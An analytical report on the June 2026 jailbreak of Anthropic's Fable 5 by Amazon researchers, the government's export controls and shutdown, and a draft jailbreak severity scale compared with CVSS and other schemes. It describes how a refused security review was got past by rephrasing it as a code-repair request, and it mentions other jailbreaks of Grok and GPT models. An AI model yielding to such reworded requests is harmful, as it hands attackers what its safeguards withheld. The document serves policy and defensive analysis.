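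Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify software flaws despite its safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the model refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then did some manual work to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. An attacker could use the same process to look for flaws.

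*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a call that White House officials had arranged to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but added that the hacking abilities of every leading company's models were a concern. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. According to PBS, the president shared the concern.

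Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and didn't explain the threat.

Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter imposing export controls that required Anthropic to get the government's approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

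### Whether Amazon had permission

The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic had authorised Amazon's test. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's usage policy requires testers to get permission before attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and neither the investment nor the membership amounts to that permission. In its statement of June 12 and its account of June 30, Anthropic neither said that it had given permission nor accused Amazon of breaking the policy.

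Amazon's reason for testing is also unclear. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. That might explain why Jassy raised the subject with officials, but a government can't waive a company's rules on the company's behalf. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

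Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, argued that the researchers hadn't bypassed a guardrail, because asking for repairs is an ordinary use of the model. If she is right, they needed no permission. But they got the repairs by rewording a request that the model had refused, and a provider's monitor could reasonably flag that as an attempt to evade the refusal. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the problem. An independent researcher who got the repairs the same way from a personal account would have had much less assurance of keeping that account.

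### What each side said

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's account on June 13, which Tom's Hardware reports in detail in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious.

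A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first responded that "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic announced its repair on June 30, and it could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. The only demand it could have met that afternoon was to withdraw the models, but it left them running until the order arrived. Sacks was therefore right that Anthropic didn't withdraw Fable 5 when asked, but that doesn't show the company was unwilling to repair the model.

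Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. On June 12, it said that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When it later tested several models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Anthropic hadn't mentioned in its first statement that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It reports that every model it tested could write such code too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

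About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They pointed out that defenders had lost a useful tool while attackers could still use other models.

### How far the comparison goes

Sacks judged how serious the jailbreak was by what the safeguards were protecting, while Anthropic looked at the output the model had produced. Anthropic's measure is more useful for deciding whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawing Fable 5 doesn't deprive attackers of an ability they can get from GPT-5.5.

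The evidence for Anthropic's conclusion has a gap, though. Kahn reports that the Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. When weaker models find the same flaws, this shows that the flaws were easy to find, but the technique might still get Fable 5 to find harder ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe a better test, which would apply the technique to code with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

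The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called Anthropic's position ironic because the company had spent months warning about models like Mythos and now had to argue that existing models could do the same things. The two claims are compatible, because Mythos alarmed people mainly by being able to find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack by itself, which the Amazon technique didn't unlock. But officials who had heard those warnings were unlikely to accept within an afternoon that this gap was harmless.

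Anthropic had also just called for governments to have the power to block risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported on June 10 in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic answered that it wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. The administration had threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign company's access to Mythos. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the model, although Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this during the talks about the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over a separate dispute, which Sacks said had nothing to do with the decision. The controls therefore don't reliably show how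 serious the government thought the jailbreak was.

### The repair and its cost

Officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had said this was probably impossible but hadn't offered a proof. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. That makes the officials' reported demand unachievable, but the proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they could do.

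The government settled for the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic reached an agreement with the Commerce Department to release the models with the new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was too pessimistic about a fix, at least for the exact technique in the report, but right that defenders would be worse off, since the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports how well the classifier blocks the technique but not how many more harmless requests it blocks, and it is hard to tell whether the fix was worthwhile without both figures.

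Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes their view of the old safeguards, the government's own experts offer little support for the decision to suspend the model.

Treating a minor finding as an emergency can also make companies less willing to hear about later findings. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

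### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Soon after Fable 5 returned, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies also planned a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks.

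The draft rates each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts' work, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | One flaw | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
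| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Reviewers add up the scores and convert the total into a level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

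Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak that takes weeks of expert prompting to reproduce, but then produces attacks that would help a professional hacker, would score high for gain and low for ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If nine of the ten flaws the model reports don't exist, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the real one.

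Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons they might raise it, such as a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free component for Java programs called Log4j. The flaw let attackers run almost any code they wanted on an affected system. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* cites an estimate that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

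Suppose someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Other tools that can find it | None, by assumption | Every scanner |
| Capability gain | Above zero | Zero |
| Next step | Score the other three axes | Stop |
| Result | A more severe rating | CJS-0 |

In 2021, the jailbreak would have given the attacker something no other tool could. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, which would keep the total down. But reviewers could then raise the level, because the draft specifically mentions new, hard-to-find critical flaws in widely used software.

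Today, a jailbreak that produced exactly the same answer would be rated CJS-0, because an attacker can find the flaw with an ordinary scanner. Companies that never patched their copies of Log4j are still vulnerable. The rating means only that blocking the model's answer would do almost nothing to protect them.

The same reasoning largely settles the June dispute. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique had a capability gain of about zero. If the gain was exactly zero, the technique would be CJS-0, even though it was easy to use and is now public. Anthropic drafted the scale just after the dispute and made its own main argument from it the first step. That doesn't make the step wrong, and Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is helping to develop the scale. But an official alarmed that such a simple request got past the safeguards can't reflect that concern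 in the score without first disputing the comparison.

A falling score can also be misleading. If a careless developer released a model that writes exploits for anyone who asks, jailbreaks that get exploits out of other companies' models would score as less severe, even though attackers as a whole would be better equipped. That is reasonable for a provider deciding what to repair first, but a government that used the scores to track the overall danger would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

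The draft compares a jailbreak with "publicly deployed" tools, but it isn't entirely clear whether these include models that attackers must jailbreak first. FAR.AI estimated in the summer that a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker about $206. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, many jailbreaks of better-defended models would be rated less severe. Otherwise, the scale may overstate what those jailbreaks add.

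### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Security teams have long rated software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The Log4Shell flaw has a score of 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* divides the main factors into base metrics, which stay the same over time and wherever the software runs; threat metrics, which change over time; and environmental metrics, which depend on the user's own systems.

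| | CVSS | CJS draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A flaw in software | A way past a model's safeguards |
| Range | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4 |
| Effect of time | Separate threat metrics | Built into capability gain and discoverability |
| Missing information | Assumes the worst threat and environment | No general rule |
| The user's own systems | Environmental metrics | No axis |

The lack of an axis for the user's systems is a weakness. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is much more serious when the model can change a company's live systems by itself than when it runs a customer service chatbot. Microsoft similarly argued in 2024 that severity should depend on a jailbreak's consequences. CVSS has a place for this information, but most organisations haven't adapted scores to their own circumstances.

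The use of CVSS also shows the risk of letting a score trigger a response automatically. For years, US government agencies set repair deadlines using CVSS base scores, which don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The government has since replaced those deadlines with a method that considers more than severity. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and using it can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

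EPSS draws on attack records from several security companies. Nobody has comparable data for jailbreaks, and providers keep most of their evidence of successful jailbreaks to themselves. A CJS level will therefore depend more on experts' opinions than an EPSS score does.

A request about a serious flaw isn't necessarily dangerous. *CyberDualEval* (2026) scores requests for code that demonstrates a flaw by how much closer a correct and minimal answer would bring someone to a usable attack. Two requests about the same critical flaw can get very different scores, such as when one is for a harmless check that the flaw is present and the other is for a reusable exploit. A reviewer who judged a jailbreak only by the CVSS scores of the flaws it revealed would miss this difference.

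0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, had a scale for jailbreaks before Anthropic did, with scores from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of the score on the range of companies and models affected, 30% on flexibility across subjects and 30% on the danger of the output. A jailbreak therefore scores higher if it works on five companies' models than if it works on a single model. Anthropic's draft defines breadth as the number of attacks a technique helps with, not the number of models it works on, so the two scales could easily rank the same jailbreaks in a different order.

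### When the provider keeps the score

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to providers grading the jailbreaks of their own products, often with private criteria. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to call a successful attack minor. It may also worry about lawsuits, because a written record that it knew about a critical flaw could help prove negligence. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. The two report that companies still dispute its severity ratings and decide for themselves when to make repairs.

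Some reports get no severity grade. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the maker of Grok a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

Publishing the criteria lets outsiders challenge a rating, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want similar scales for other dangers. However, the rule that reviewers can't lower a calculated level gives limited protection, because the provider also chooses the scores that go into the calculation. If it scores the capability gain as zero, the calculation produces no higher level for reviewers to lower.

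Capability gain is also the hardest axis for an outsider to check. The reviewer has to choose which other models to try, how to prompt them and how many attempts to allow. A weaker model may find a flaw easily when someone shows it the right fifty lines of code, but not when it has to search a whole program. Anthropic could make its ratings more credible by publishing these choices, or by letting the person who reported the jailbreak choose some of the comparisons.

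Scoring discoverability gives researchers an incentive to publish jailbreaks. A jailbreak can score zero on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum once it is public. This reflects the real risk, but a researcher who thinks a provider is ignoring a report could raise the jailbreak's severity rating by publishing it. Bounties based on CJS level would also reward publication. A provider could avoid this by basing payment on the other three axes.

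Researchers and officials, like providers, have an interest in the result. A researcher who is paid by severity wants a high score. Officials may want to look tough or avoid blame for an attack. In June, Anthropic got an outside opinion from Moussouris, but it chose her itself after the dispute had begun. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials considered her a "radical Democrat". An expert whom both sides had accepted in advance would have been much harder to dismiss.

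Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve overruling the expert, and the company would publish how often it did so. In the longer term, the two want a clearing house that would grade reports, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and keep the details secret while companies fixed the problems. They based the idea on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it depends on companies choosing to take part.

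With such a clearing house, the government might have received Amazon's report with a technical rating, instead of first hearing about it from a chief executive by phone. Officials could still have ignored the rating, and a careful review might have taken longer than they were willing to wait. Because the participating companies would pay for the bounties, the clearing house would need protection against losing money when it gave a high score.

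### Promises to the government and later proposals

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government of them. It would also share the safeguards it built in response, so that officials could test them independently, and would show the government its reports on misuse before publishing them. It promised to take part in the government's clearing house for software flaws, which a presidential order had created on June 2. It was also setting up a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, it would start work on temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

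Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks are significant. It considered Amazon's jailbreak to be minor, so this promise might not have required it to tell the government anything in June, and officials would still have heard about it from Jassy. A duty to pass on every report above a certain CJS level would be clearer, but it would have the same problem if Anthropic alone set the level. Sharing a short summary of every credible report would leave the provider with less to decide, but officials would receive many trivial ones.

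In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. A shared scale would make it easier to compare findings such as Amazon's with the universal jailbreak that, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. But the forum's members would still rate flaws in their own products.

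Resilient Cyber would prefer an organisation with broader membership to own the scale. It suggests OWASP, which is working with people from NIST, the National Security Agency and several AI companies to develop a scoring system for AI flaws in general. The author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias.

Another proposal would give the job to the government. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies to publish hazard levels for AI within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as federal examiners do at large banks. The levels would apply to models, so someone would still have to rate individual jailbreaks. The examiners could, however, check a company's ratings without waiting for a dispute.

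None of these proposals has the force of law, and the government has kept its own threshold. In June, an official told Axios that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. Someone familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". The threshold is based on a model's capability, so a company could still need the administration's approval to release its next model even if every jailbreak of its current one were rated CJS-0.
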